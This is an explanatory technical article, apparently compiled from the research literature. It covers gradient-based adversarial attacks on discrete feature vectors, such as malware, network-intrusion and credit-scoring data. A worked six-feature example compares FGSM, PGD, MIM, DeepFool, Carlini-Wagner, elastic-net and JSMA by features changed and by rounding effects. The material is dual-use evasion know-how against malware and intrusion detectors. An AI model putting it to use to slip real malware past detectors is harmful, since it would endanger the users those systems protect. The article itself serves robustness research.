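# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on discrete feature vectors: success rate, features changed and computing cost

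## Feature vectors, classifiers and adversarial examples

A gradient-based adversarial attack uses a classifier's derivatives to find a change to an input that makes the classifier get it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The best-known attacks were developed for image recognition, most of them between 2016 and 2018: Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack), PGD (projected gradient descent) and MIM (the momentum iterative method). They are well suited to images because a pixel can change by an amount too small to see. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that gradient methods apply directly to images because images have a continuous domain.

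Classifiers such as malware detectors, intrusion detectors and credit-scoring models usually work on discrete feature vectors rather than images. A discrete feature vector is a list of inputs, some or all of which can take only separate values, such as yes/no flags, counts or categories. Researchers have run the image attacks on these vectors too, and they compare the attacks by how often they succeed, how many features they change and how long they take. To interpret these comparisons, readers need to know what the features are and what a "small" change to them means, which is less obvious than it is for an image.

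### From a program, a connection or a loan to a list of numbers

Most classifiers need a list of fixed length as input, but programs vary in length. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of more than 3.2 million files, turns each Windows program into 2,568 numbers. These include the file's size, its entropy (roughly, how random its bytes look), its number of sections, and 88 entries for errors and warnings from parsing the file. Some lists inside a program also vary in length, so a hash function assigns each item in them to one of a fixed number of slots.

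Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, used a simpler feature vector for Android apps. Each entry is 1 if the app has a particular property, such as access to the internet, and 0 if it doesn't. Such vectors are very long, and nearly all their entries are 0. DREBIN, the collection of apps they used, has 545,333 features, and an app has about 48 of them on average, according to *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018).

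For network traffic, each feature vector usually describes one connection. The UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning* documents data from a simulated US Air Force network, used in a 1999 contest. Each record holds the connection's duration in seconds, its protocol and service, the bytes sent each way, a 0/1 flag for a successful login, the number of failed logins, and the number of connections to the same host in the past two seconds.

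A loan application is already close to a vector. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) describes 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975 with 20 features each, including the amount, the purpose, the type of housing and how long the borrower has held their current job. It corrects UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a widely used version with severe errors in its coding.

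### What counts as a small change

| Type | Example | Permitted values | Smallest sensible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | telephone in the borrower's name | 0 or 1 | a flip |
| Count | failed logins | 0, 1, 2, … | one more or one fewer |
| Ordinal | years in the job, in bands | ordered codes | a step to the next band |
| Categorical | purpose of the loan | names without an order | a swap for another name |
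| Continuous | entropy of a file | any value in a range | any fraction |

Dataset labels for feature types are not always reliable. The KDD archive lists the number of failed logins as "continuous", although it can only be a whole number, so an attack that relies on this label can return a value such as 2.4.

Categories must be converted to numbers before a classifier can multiply and add them. Writing rented, owned and free housing as 1, 2 and 3 would put owning halfway between the other two, and a model may learn this spurious order. *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework* (2021) avoids this problem with one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical feature with several 0/1 columns, exactly one of which is 1. Renting becomes (1, 0, 0) and owning (0, 1, 0), so moving from one to the other changes two columns together. Values in between, such as (0.6,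 0.4, 0), don't describe any kind of housing. The encoding also makes vectors much wider. In that study's intrusion data, encoding three categorical features increased the total number of features from 42 to 122.

Ordinal features can keep integer codes because their values have a real order, but the spacing between the codes is a convention. In the credit data, "unemployed" and "under one year in the job" are one step apart, as are "four to seven years" and "seven or more".

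A "small" change is not well defined for categorical features. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, give the example of a classifier that reads the system functions a program calls. A call that writes a file could be replaced with one that reads a file or one that writes to the system registry, and neither is closer to the original in any sense a gradient could use.

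*TabAttackBench*, a November 2025 benchmark by He, Ouyang and colleagues, includes an example of an attack on a loan record. The attack changes the duration from 24 months to 31.3, the amount from 2,384 marks to 4,606 and the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6, which flips the model's prediction from "no default" to "default". He and colleagues present these changes as minor yet realistic. That seems generous, because the amount nearly doubles, the applicant becomes five years younger, and the dataset records months and years as whole numbers.

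Pixels are technically discrete too, since most image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the steps are very small. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a large image classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one step out of 255. A yes/no feature has only one step in total. Researchers commonly rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 before training, which hides this difference. After rescaling, a change of 0.3 is 15 units for a count that ranges from 0 to 50, but it is impossible for a yes/no feature.

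### Scores, losses and gradients

A classifier computes one or more scores from a vector x and uses them to assign a label. With two classes, one score s(x) and a threshold are enough. With more classes, a neural network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive shares that sum to 1. The classifier then picks the class with the largest share.

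A small linear classifier makes this concrete, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. It has six yes/no features, the weights w = (3, 2, 1, −0.5, −1.4, −2.5) and the constant −2. It flags an input when the score is above 0. The input x = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) has the first three features and lacks the rest, so

s(x) = 3 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 4

and the classifier flags it.

The loss measures how badly the classifier does on an input whose true label is known. For an input that should be flagged, a standard choice is L = ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the classifier's score. This loss is close to 0 when the score is high (about 0.018 at s = 4) and grows as the score drops. An attacker tries to increase the loss, which in this case means lowering the score.

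The gradient with respect to the input gives the rate at which the score or the loss changes when each feature alone changes by a tiny amount. Training instead holds the data fixed and differentiates with respect to the weights. For a linear score, the gradient is w for every input. The gradient of the loss in the example is about −0.018 times w, or (−0.054, −0.036, −0.018, 0.009, 0.025, 0.045). Lowering the first three features and raising the last three therefore increases the loss, and changes to the first and last features have the largest effect.

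In a linear classifier, these rates also hold for a full flip from 0 to 1. In a neural network they may not, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a binary feature can only change by 1. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x − 0.5) has zero slope at x = 0, so the gradient gives no reason to change the feature, yet setting x to 1 raises the output by 0.5.

Computing an exact gradient requires the model's parameters, so these are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to those parameters. Carlini and Wagner assume only this access, while NIST's broader definition also includes knowledge of the training data. NIST acknowledges that these assumptions are very strong and says they are usually made to test a system against the worst case.

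### Four distances

Attacks need a number for how far the altered vector x′ is from the original x. Four are in common use, all computed from the change x′ − x:

- ℓ0 is the number of entries that differ.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change to any one entry.

Suppose a record of four counts goes from (2, 5, 9, 1) to (5, 5, 5, 1). The change is (3, 0, −4, 0). Two entries differ, the absolute changes add up to 7, the straight-line distance is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the largest absolute change is 4. In the second row of the table, every count instead increases by one.

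| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The second change is smaller by three of the four distances but twice as large by ℓ0. A change is sparse if it alters few features, regardless of how much it alters each one. Minimising ℓ2 or ℓ∞ does not specifically favour sparse changes.

If an attack flips k features in a 0/1 vector, the ℓ0 and ℓ1 distances from the original are both k, the ℓ2 distance is √k, and the ℓ∞ distance is 1 for any k ≥ 1. An ℓ∞ limit below 1 therefore permits no valid change, while a limit of 1 permits any number of flips.

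### Bounded and minimum-distance attacks

A bounded attack fixes a budget ε, the largest change it may make in a stated norm, and raises the loss as far as it can within that budget. With y for the true label:

maximise L(x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

PGD and MIM work this way, as does their one-step ancestor FGSM (the fast gradient sign method). A minimum-distance attack has no budget and looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

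minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over x′, subject to x′ receiving a label other than y

DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the elastic net attack belong here. He and colleagues use the name "unbounded" for this kind.

The six-feature example shows that minimum-distance and bounded attacks can give different results, here under ℓ0 distance with only flips allowed. No single flip is enough for evasion, because the best one, removing the first feature, lowers the score by 3 and leaves it at 1. Removing the first feature and adding the last brings the score to −1.5, so the minimum distance is 2. A bounded attack with a budget of three flips would also remove the second feature and reach −3.5. It changes more features than evasion requires because its objective rewards a higher loss and does not penalize changes within the budget.

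Neither problem, as written, restricts x′ to vectors that could occur. For images, researchers add the condition that each pixel stays between 0 and 1. Discrete vectors need a stricter condition, that every entry takes a permitted value and features that depend on one another remain consistent.

Studies that compare attacks report up to three measures, and *Examining Adversarial Learning against Graph-based IoT Malware Detection Systems* (Abusnaina, Khormali and colleagues, 2019) reports all three. The misclassification rate, or attack success rate, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. The number of changed features, or ℓ0 distance, is usually averaged over the inputs. Crafting time is the computing time needed to produce one adversarial example.

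### Keyword counts in PDF files

Attacks on discrete features are older than the image methods. *Wild Patterns* (2017), Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli's history of the field, traces them to work on spam filters in 2004–2006. Those filters were linear, and the attacks disguised "bad" words or added "good" ones, beginning with the words with the largest weights. Nonlinear classifiers then came to be seen as safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tried to evade a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked on 0.025% of the malicious examples.

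In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the gradient to find which features a nonlinear classifier was sensitive to. The features were counts of about 100 keywords in a PDF file, each capped at 100. The attack could only increase these counts, because adding objects to a PDF is easy but removing them tends to corrupt the file. It pushed the classifier's score as low as possible within an ℓ1 limit, here the number of keywords added. Biggio and colleagues preferred this to stopping just past the threshold, because a defender can catch a borderline case by moving the threshold slightly. Gradient steps also pass through vectors that cannot exist, so they proposed moving to the valid neighbour that best matches the gradient's direction.

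With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that weights and adds its features, like the six-feature example) missed almost every malicious file after the attack added 5 to 10 keywords. The number of added keywords can be larger than the number of changed features. The gradient of a linear score is constant, so the attack kept raising the same keyword count until it reached the cap, and ten additions could well change only one feature, which is an ℓ0 distance of 1.

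The neural networks in the experiment looked much harder to evade than they were, because their score was almost flat over large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack stalled after a few steps. Evasion became far more frequent once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each vector towards those of legitimate files. In an image experiment that the paper labels a toy example, a classifier mistakes an altered handwritten 3 for a 7.

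## How each attack chooses its changes

This section covers the eight attacks that Abusnaina, Khormali and colleagues ran against a malware detector in *Adversarial Learning Attacks on Graph-based IoT Malware Detection Systems*. Every attack starts from a gradient, but they use different parts of it, which largely determines how many features they change.

In the six-feature example, the weights are w = (3, 2, 1, −0.5, −1.4, −2.5) and the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) scores 4. An attack succeeds when it brings the score to 0 or below. Most of these attacks let a feature take any value between 0 and 1, so the results below contain fractions that still need rounding.

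### Sign steps: FGSM, PGD and MIM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method from a linear model. Suppose an attacker may move each feature by at most ε, which is an ℓ∞ budget, and wants to shift a linear score as far as possible. Each feature contributes its weight times its move, independently of the others. The best choice is therefore to move every feature by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

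x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function returns 1, −1 or 0, so the size of a nonzero gradient doesn't affect how far a feature moves. A feature with a gradient of 0.0001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 5.

In the six-feature example, the absolute weights add up to 10.4, so the score after the step is 4 − 10.4ε, which reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.385. The attack fails at ε = 0.3, where the score is 0.88, and succeeds at ε = 0.4, where the score is −0.16 and the altered vector is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). All six features change, including the fourth, which accounts for only 0.2 of the 4.16-point drop in the score. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a software library of attacks, describes an option that raises ε in equal steps until the label changes. With steps of 0.1, it would stop at ε = 0.4.

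The budget is this large because the vector is short. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the total shift grows with the number of features, while the ℓ∞ distance stays at ε. With 600 features of the same average absolute weight and the same score of 4, a budget of about 0.004 would be enough. Image classifiers have many input features, so changes too small to see can fool them.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used a much larger budget, ε = 0.25, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a simple classifier then got 99.9% of the images wrong. They defend this budget by noting that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits after the change. This defence doesn't apply to most binary features, such as whether an app has a permission, because they can't take values between 0 and 1.

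Software usually clips the result to the permitted range, so a yes/no feature that is already 1 cannot go up. In the six-feature example, every feature has room to move in the direction that lowers the score. In a typical 0/1 vector, some features already have the value that favours the attacker, so they don't change. A sign step therefore changes every feature that has both a non-zero gradient and room to move.

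Projected gradient descent repeats the sign step with a smaller step size α. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)))

where Π moves the result to the nearest point within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, that means clipping each feature to between its original value minus ε and its original value plus ε. The attack computes a new gradient at every step. Nothing in the update stops it once the label has changed, and nothing pulls a feature back to its original value. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, PGD takes four steps in the six-feature example and arrives at the same vector as FGSM.

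Mądry and colleagues started PGD from random points within the budget to explore more of the loss surface, but not every study that reports PGD does this. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) lists the random start as an optional setting. The random start affects the number of changed features because the noise also moves features whose gradient is zero, and no later step moves them back. Clipping removes the noise only where it pushed a feature out of its range, which happens about half the time for a yes/no feature.

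The momentum iterative method replaces the current gradient with a running total. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, give two updates:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier total each iteration keeps. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm keeps one very large gradient from dominating the total. Dong and colleagues set the step size α to ε/T for T iterations, so the total movement cannot exceed the budget ε. If μ = 1 and the scaled gradient for one feature is 0.6 at the first step and −0.4 at the second, the running total is 0.6 and then 0.2. MIM therefore raises the feature twice, whereas PGD would raise it and then lower it. With μ = 0, the method is plain iterated FGSM. In a linear model, the gradient never changes direction, so momentum makes no difference.

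Dong and colleagues added momentum to make adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they also fool classifiers whose gradients the attacker never saw. They attacked Inception v3, an image classifier, and then tried the altered images on another, Inception v4. Plain iteration fooled Inception v4 22.8% of the time, and MIM fooled it 48.8% of the time. Both methods fooled Inception v3 itself 100% of the time, and their success rates were within 0.1 percentage points of each other on the other three classifiers attacked directly. There is therefore little reason to expect MIM to beat PGD in white-box studies on tabular data.

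### DeepFool's step to the boundary

DeepFool has no budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with the shortest straight line from a point to the boundary of a linear classifier. That line runs parallel to the weights, and its end point has a formula:

r = −(s(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w

The squared weights in the six-feature example add up to 22.46, so r is −4/22.46 times w, or about (−0.53, −0.36, −0.18, 0.09, 0.25, 0.45). All six features move in proportion to their weights, so the first moves six times as far as the fourth. The ℓ2 length of the change is 0.84.

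For a neural network, DeepFool proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current point.
2. Treat the classifier as if it were linear with that gradient, and apply the formula.
3. Repeat from the new point until the label changes.

These steps tend to end on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 to cross it, which brings the score in the example to −0.08. With more than two classes, the attack computes the distance to the linearised boundary of every other class and steps towards the closest. Each distance is the gap between the current class's score and the other class's score, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. The attacker cannot choose which wrong label results, but this is no limitation for a two-class detector, which has only one wrong label.

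The formula doesn't limit the range of a feature. In the example, every feature stays between 0 and 1. If the third feature had started at 0, the score would have been 3 and DeepFool would have moved that feature to −0.13, so an implementation has to clip the result. Clipping undoes part of the change, so the label may revert.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that DeepFool's changes to images were about five times smaller than FGSM's. Part of that gap comes from how they compared the two attacks. They measured size in ℓ2, which DeepFool minimises and FGSM does not. They also gave FGSM a single ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, although many would have needed less. In the six-feature example, a sign step just large enough to fool the classifier is only 12% longer in ℓ2 than DeepFool's.

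Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced the virtual adversarial method (VAM) in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. VAM looks for the change within an ℓ2 limit that most alters the classifier's output probabilities, without using the true label. They designed it to make classifiers smoother during training, so it does not specifically aim for a wrong label.

### Carlini-Wagner: distance and label in one objective

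DeepFool finds a nearby point on the other side of the boundary and stops. Carlini and Wagner instead treat the search as an optimisation problem, with one term for the distance and one for the label:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i and t is the class the attacker wants. While some other class has a higher logit than t, f is positive and can be reduced further. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum as soon as t's logit equals the highest of the others. A larger κ requires t's logit to exceed the others by a margin, which increases the distance from the original input. With two classes, the difference between the logits is the score, so in the six-feature example f is max(s, 0).

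Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f. The worst, ordinary cross-entropy loss, gave distances about three times as large as the best. Its gradient is tiny when the classifier is confident and grows quickly as the attack proceeds, so no single value of c suits the whole search. In the six-feature example, the gradient of the loss grows from 0.018 times the weights at a score of 4 to 0.5 times the weights at the boundary, while the gradient of the score is constant.

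The constant c sets how much the label matters relative to the distance. In the example, the best change for a small c is −c/2 times w, which lowers the score to only 2.88 at c = 0.1 and 0.63 at c = 0.3. At c ≈ 0.356 the score reaches 0, and the change is (−0.53, −0.36, −0.18, 0.09, 0.25, 0.45), the same as DeepFool's. A larger c gives the same answer, because f is flat beyond the boundary and going further would only add distance. The two attacks agree here because the model is linear and only one point on the boundary is closest to x.

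In a neural network, c has to be chosen with more care. If it is too large, the first steps move towards a new label regardless of distance, and the search can end far from the original. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works is usually best. They find it by binary search, rerunning the whole optimisation for each value. They also restart from random points near the original, in case the optimiser gets stuck in a poor local minimum.

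To keep every feature between 0 and 1, they don't optimise x′ directly. They introduce a new variable v for each feature and set

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any value of v gives a feature within range and needs no clipping. But a feature of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite v, so implementations start from a very large finite one, where the tanh curve is almost flat and a change in v barely moves the feature. Some pixels in an image start there, but all the features in a 0/1 vector do, so plain gradient descent would make slow progress at first. Carlini and Wagner use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, which should reduce this problem.

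The same paper also describes an ℓ0 attack, which tries to minimize the number of changed features. It runs the ℓ2 attack, resets the features whose changes matter least to their original values, and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest, repeating this until the ℓ2 attack no longer succeeds. In the six-feature example, it changes only features 1 and 6, by −0.79 and 0.66. The number of features Carlini-Wagner changes can therefore depend on the version used, which is unclear when a study doesn't name the norm.

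### Elastic net: a penalty that removes small changes

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, kept Carlini and Wagner's f and added an ℓ1 term with a weight β:

minimise c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

With β = 0 this is the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack. The tanh substitution did not work with the extra term, since changing β hardly affected the results. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the ℓ1 norm having no derivative at zero, and they use iterative shrinkage-thresholding instead. Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step on the other two terms and then compares every feature with its original value. If a feature is within β of its original value, the algorithm restores that value exactly. Otherwise, it moves the feature β closer to its original value and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

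In the first iteration of the six-feature example, with c = 1 and a step size of 0.01, the gradient step moves the features by (−0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0.005, 0.014, 0.025). A threshold of 0.01 then shrinks each change by up to 0.01, leaving (−0.02, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.004, 0.015). Features 3 and 4 return to their original values because their gradients, though not zero, are too small to move them by more than the threshold.

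Solving the whole objective for the example, with c just large enough to reach the boundary, shows how β thins out the change:

| β | Change to the six features | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.53, −0.36, −0.18, 0.09, 0.25, 0.45) | 6 |
| 1 | (−0.70, −0.30, 0, 0, 0.06, 0.50) | 4 |
| 2 | (−0.79, −0.19, 0, 0, 0, 0.49) | 3 |
| 5.2 or more | (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.4) | 2 |

The last row shows the smallest possible ℓ1 change. Moving the first feature from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 3, and moving the sixth by 0.4 lowers it by the remaining 1.

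The β in this table differs from the β in the software. The shrinkage rule that Chen and colleagues print subtracts β itself, whereas the standard algorithm subtracts β times the step size. With their initial step size of 0.01, a threshold of 0.01 therefore acts like β = 1 in the objective, and it selects the same four features as the β = 1 row of the table. A β that looks negligible in their rule can thus strongly affect how many features change.

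The attack keeps every successful vector it passes through and returns the one with the smallest distance. The user chooses whether to measure distance by ℓ1 alone or by the sum of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 terms.

### JSMA: picking features one pair at a time

The other attacks can adjust all features at once. JSMA selects a few features and moves each by a fixed amount. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, compute the Jacobian, a table with the derivative of every class's output with respect to every feature. From it they give each feature a saliency score for the class t that the attacker wants. With Fⱼ for the output for class j:

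a = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ and b = the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all j ≠ t

saliency of feature i = 0 if a < 0 or b > 0, and a · |b| otherwise

A high score means that raising the feature increases the output for t and reduces the combined output for the other classes. The attack raises the feature with the highest score, computes a new Jacobian, and repeats until the classifier returns t or the number of changed features reaches a set limit.

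Few single features meet both conditions, so in practice Papernot and colleagues add the derivatives of two features and score the pair. In their example, one pixel (a = 5, b = 0.1) fails because b is positive, and another (a = −0.5, b = −6) fails because a is negative. Their sums, a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, meet both conditions.

The strictness depends on what F is. Papernot and colleagues use the last layer before the softmax, where the outputs can all rise together. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* uses the softmax probabilities, which sum to 1, so any increase in the probability of t lowers the total for the other classes by the same amount. The two conditions are then equivalent, and the best pair is the two features with the largest derivatives. The original reason for changing features in pairs no longer applies, but the toolbox still does so, even when changing one feature would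 be enough.

JSMA has two settings: θ, the amount by which it changes a selected feature, and a cap on the share of features it may change. Papernot and colleagues write the cap as Υ, and it is usually called γ in software. When features are scaled from 0 to 1, θ = 1 moves a selected feature straight to its maximum, which flips a yes/no feature. A smaller θ leaves the feature at a fractional value, and JSMA can select it again. Papernot and colleagues chose θ = 1 because other values changed more features. With a cap of 14.5%, they got 97.1% of digit images classified as the class they wanted, changing an average of 32 of the 784 pixels in the successful cases. The cap can be too low for short vectors. With six features and γ = 0.1, the toolbox rounds the limit down to 0 and stops before it changes anything.

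Each run can also only raise features or only lower them, not both. Lowering features requires a separate saliency score with the conditions reversed and a negative θ. On the digits, lowering succeeded 64.7% of the time, well below the rate for raising.

Under this restriction, a run that raises features in the six-feature example can use only features 4, 5 and 6, since the others are already at 1. It picks 5 and 6, which lowers the score to 0.1, just short of success. Only one feature then remains, so the toolbox cannot form another pair and the attack fails. A run that lowers features picks 1 and 2 and succeeds with a score of −1. With θ = −0.3, it picks the same pair three times, leaving both features at 0.1 and the score at −0.5.

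A greedy attack makes the flip with the largest effect first and can either raise or lower features. It flips features 1 and 6, the two-flip minimum from the first section, and ends with a score of −1.5. This crosses the boundary by a wider margin than the JSMA run that only lowers features.

### Why the norm fixes the pattern of change

The table compares the smallest changes that reach the boundary under different norms, along with the greedy flips. Each of the first three rows has the lowest value in the column for its own norm.

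| Method | Change to the six features | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step, ε ≈ 0.385 | (−0.38, −0.38, −0.38, 0.38, 0.38, 0.38) | 6 | 2.31 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner | (−0.53, −0.36, −0.18, 0.09, 0.25, 0.45) | 6 | 1.85 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Smallest ℓ1 change | (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.4) | 2 | 1.40 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Greedy flips | (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

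The weights are identical in every row, so the differences come from how each norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any single feature. Once one feature has moved by 0.38, the others can move just as far without increasing the norm, so every feature that helps the attack at all should move by the full 0.38.

The squared ℓ2 distance is the sum of the squared changes to each feature, so a very small change adds almost nothing to it. An attack that keeps this distance small therefore does best to change every useful feature at least slightly, and to change strong features more than weak ones.

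Under ℓ1, every unit of movement counts equally, however far a feature has already moved. The score therefore falls with the least total movement when the attack changes the feature with the largest effect per unit until it reaches the end of its range, and then goes to the next. A second feature changes only because values are limited to between 0 and 1; without those limits, the first feature alone would move, by 4/3. Under ℓ0, only the number of changed features counts, so moving a feature the whole way counts the same as moving it slightly.

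Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extend DeepFool to a general ℓp norm by moving each feature in proportion to |w|^(q−1), where w is the feature's weight and q = p/(p − 1). For p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the moves are proportional to the weights. As p grows towards infinity, the exponent falls to 0 and the moves become equal in size, which gives a sign step. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the feature with the largest weight dominates. At p = 1.1 the exponent is 10, and in the six-feature example the second feature would move less than 2% as far as the first. For any p above 1, every feature with a non-zero weight still moves.

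An attack labelled ℓ1 may not make the best use of an ℓ1 budget. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* includes an ℓ1 version of FGSM that rescales the gradient to an ℓ1 length of ε. The step is proportional to the gradient, as an ℓ2 step is, so it changes all six features in the example and needs a budget of 1.85 when 1.40 would be enough. Chen and colleagues report that elastic net reached much smaller ℓ1 distances on images than methods of this type.

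*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) separates an attack's step into the Jacobian, a loss function, an optional saliency map and a norm, and rewrites the selection rules of both JSMA and DeepFool as saliency maps. In this framework, sparse and dense attacks can use the same kind of gradient. In the six-feature example, FGSM's gradient already indicates that features 1 and 6 matter most, but FGSM loses this information when it takes the gradient's sign.

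The gap between dense and sparse attacks in the number of features changed widens as vectors get longer. An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attack on a vector with thousands of relevant features will change thousands of them, even when far fewer would be enough for evasion. A high count from such an attack is mostly due to its norm, so it is a poor measure of the classifier's robustness.

### When the model is not linear

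In a linear model, FGSM, PGD and MIM all reach the same point, and DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner reach the same point as each other. In a neural network, the gradient varies with the input, so the attacks reach different points.

FGSM uses only the gradient at the original input. Dong and colleagues note that this is unreliable for large steps, because that gradient may no longer describe how the classifier behaves so far from the input. Short vectors need large steps, as the budget of 0.385 in the example shows, so the problem is likely to be worse for them than for images. PGD helps by recomputing the gradient as it moves, but it can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

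To test how much these local maxima matter, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and ran it until the loss levelled off. The final losses were very similar, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points within the budget, in nearly perpendicular directions. One run of PGD therefore seems a reasonable guide to whether the classifier can be fooled, but it gives only one of many possible answers to which features an attacker needs to change.

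Gradient-based attacks can miss an effective feature if the score is flat around the feature's current value, as with max(0, x − 0.5) in the first section. Suppose the six-feature classifier also subtracts 10 · max(0, x₇ − 0.5) for a seventh yes/no feature, currently 0. Flipping it alone would lower the score from 4 to −1, but its gradient is 0, so FGSM doesn't change it at any budget and greedy selection still flips features 1 and 6. PGD with a random start can find it only if the starting noise exceeds 0.5, which is impossible with a budget of 0.4.

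DeepFool also misses the seventh feature and returns the same change as before, with a length of 0.84. Moving the seventh feature to 0.73 and the other six about 40% as far as before would reach the boundary with a length of only 0.81. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, although they observed very small changes in practice. Carlini-Wagner could find this shorter change only if one of its random restarts began where the seventh feature has a slope.

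When the score is linear and features can be flipped independently, greedily choosing the features with the largest effects always gives the fewest flips. This guarantee also fails in a network, because the effect of one flip depends on the others, and a feature that looked best at the start may turn out to be unnecessary. JSMA, as Papernot and colleagues describe it, never reverses an earlier choice, so the number of features it changes in a successful attack is an upper limit on the minimum needed.

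Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of 1,000 images to its adversarial example and found that the logit of the target class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. This supports the linear analysis for image classifiers and the small changes their attack produces. Their measurement doesn't cover flipping a yes/no feature, which moves the feature across its entire range at once.

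## Turning fractional changes into valid discrete values

In the six-feature example, DeepFool moves the first feature from 1 to about 0.47. If that feature records whether an app has a certain permission, 0.47 doesn't describe any app. The classifier can still score the vector, and the score can fall below the threshold. In real use, though, the classifier gets its vectors from a program that reads the app and writes 0 or 1 for each property. A success rate measured on fractional vectors can therefore include successes that no real input could reproduce.

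An attack that returns fractions needs a further step to convert them into permitted values. The simplest is deterministic rounding, in which values of 0.5 or more become 1 and the rest become 0. Because rounding changes the vector after the attack has finished, it can undo the attack or make the total change much larger than necessary.

### Rounding the six-feature results

| Attack | Score before rounding | Features flipped by rounding | Score after rounding |
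|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step, ε = 0.4 | −0.16 | none | 4 |
| Sign step, ε = 0.6 | −2.24 | all six | −6.4 |
| DeepFool | −0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2, κ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2, κ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 and 6 | −1.5 |
| Elastic net, β = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Elastic net, β = 1.3 | 0 | 1 and 6 | −1.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 | 0 | 1 and 6 | −1.5 |

The sign step moves every feature by the same distance, so rounding flips either all six features or none, whatever the budget ε. At ε = 0.4, no feature crosses 0.5, and the altered vector rounds back to the original input. At ε = 0.6, every feature crosses 0.5 and flips, although two flips would be enough.

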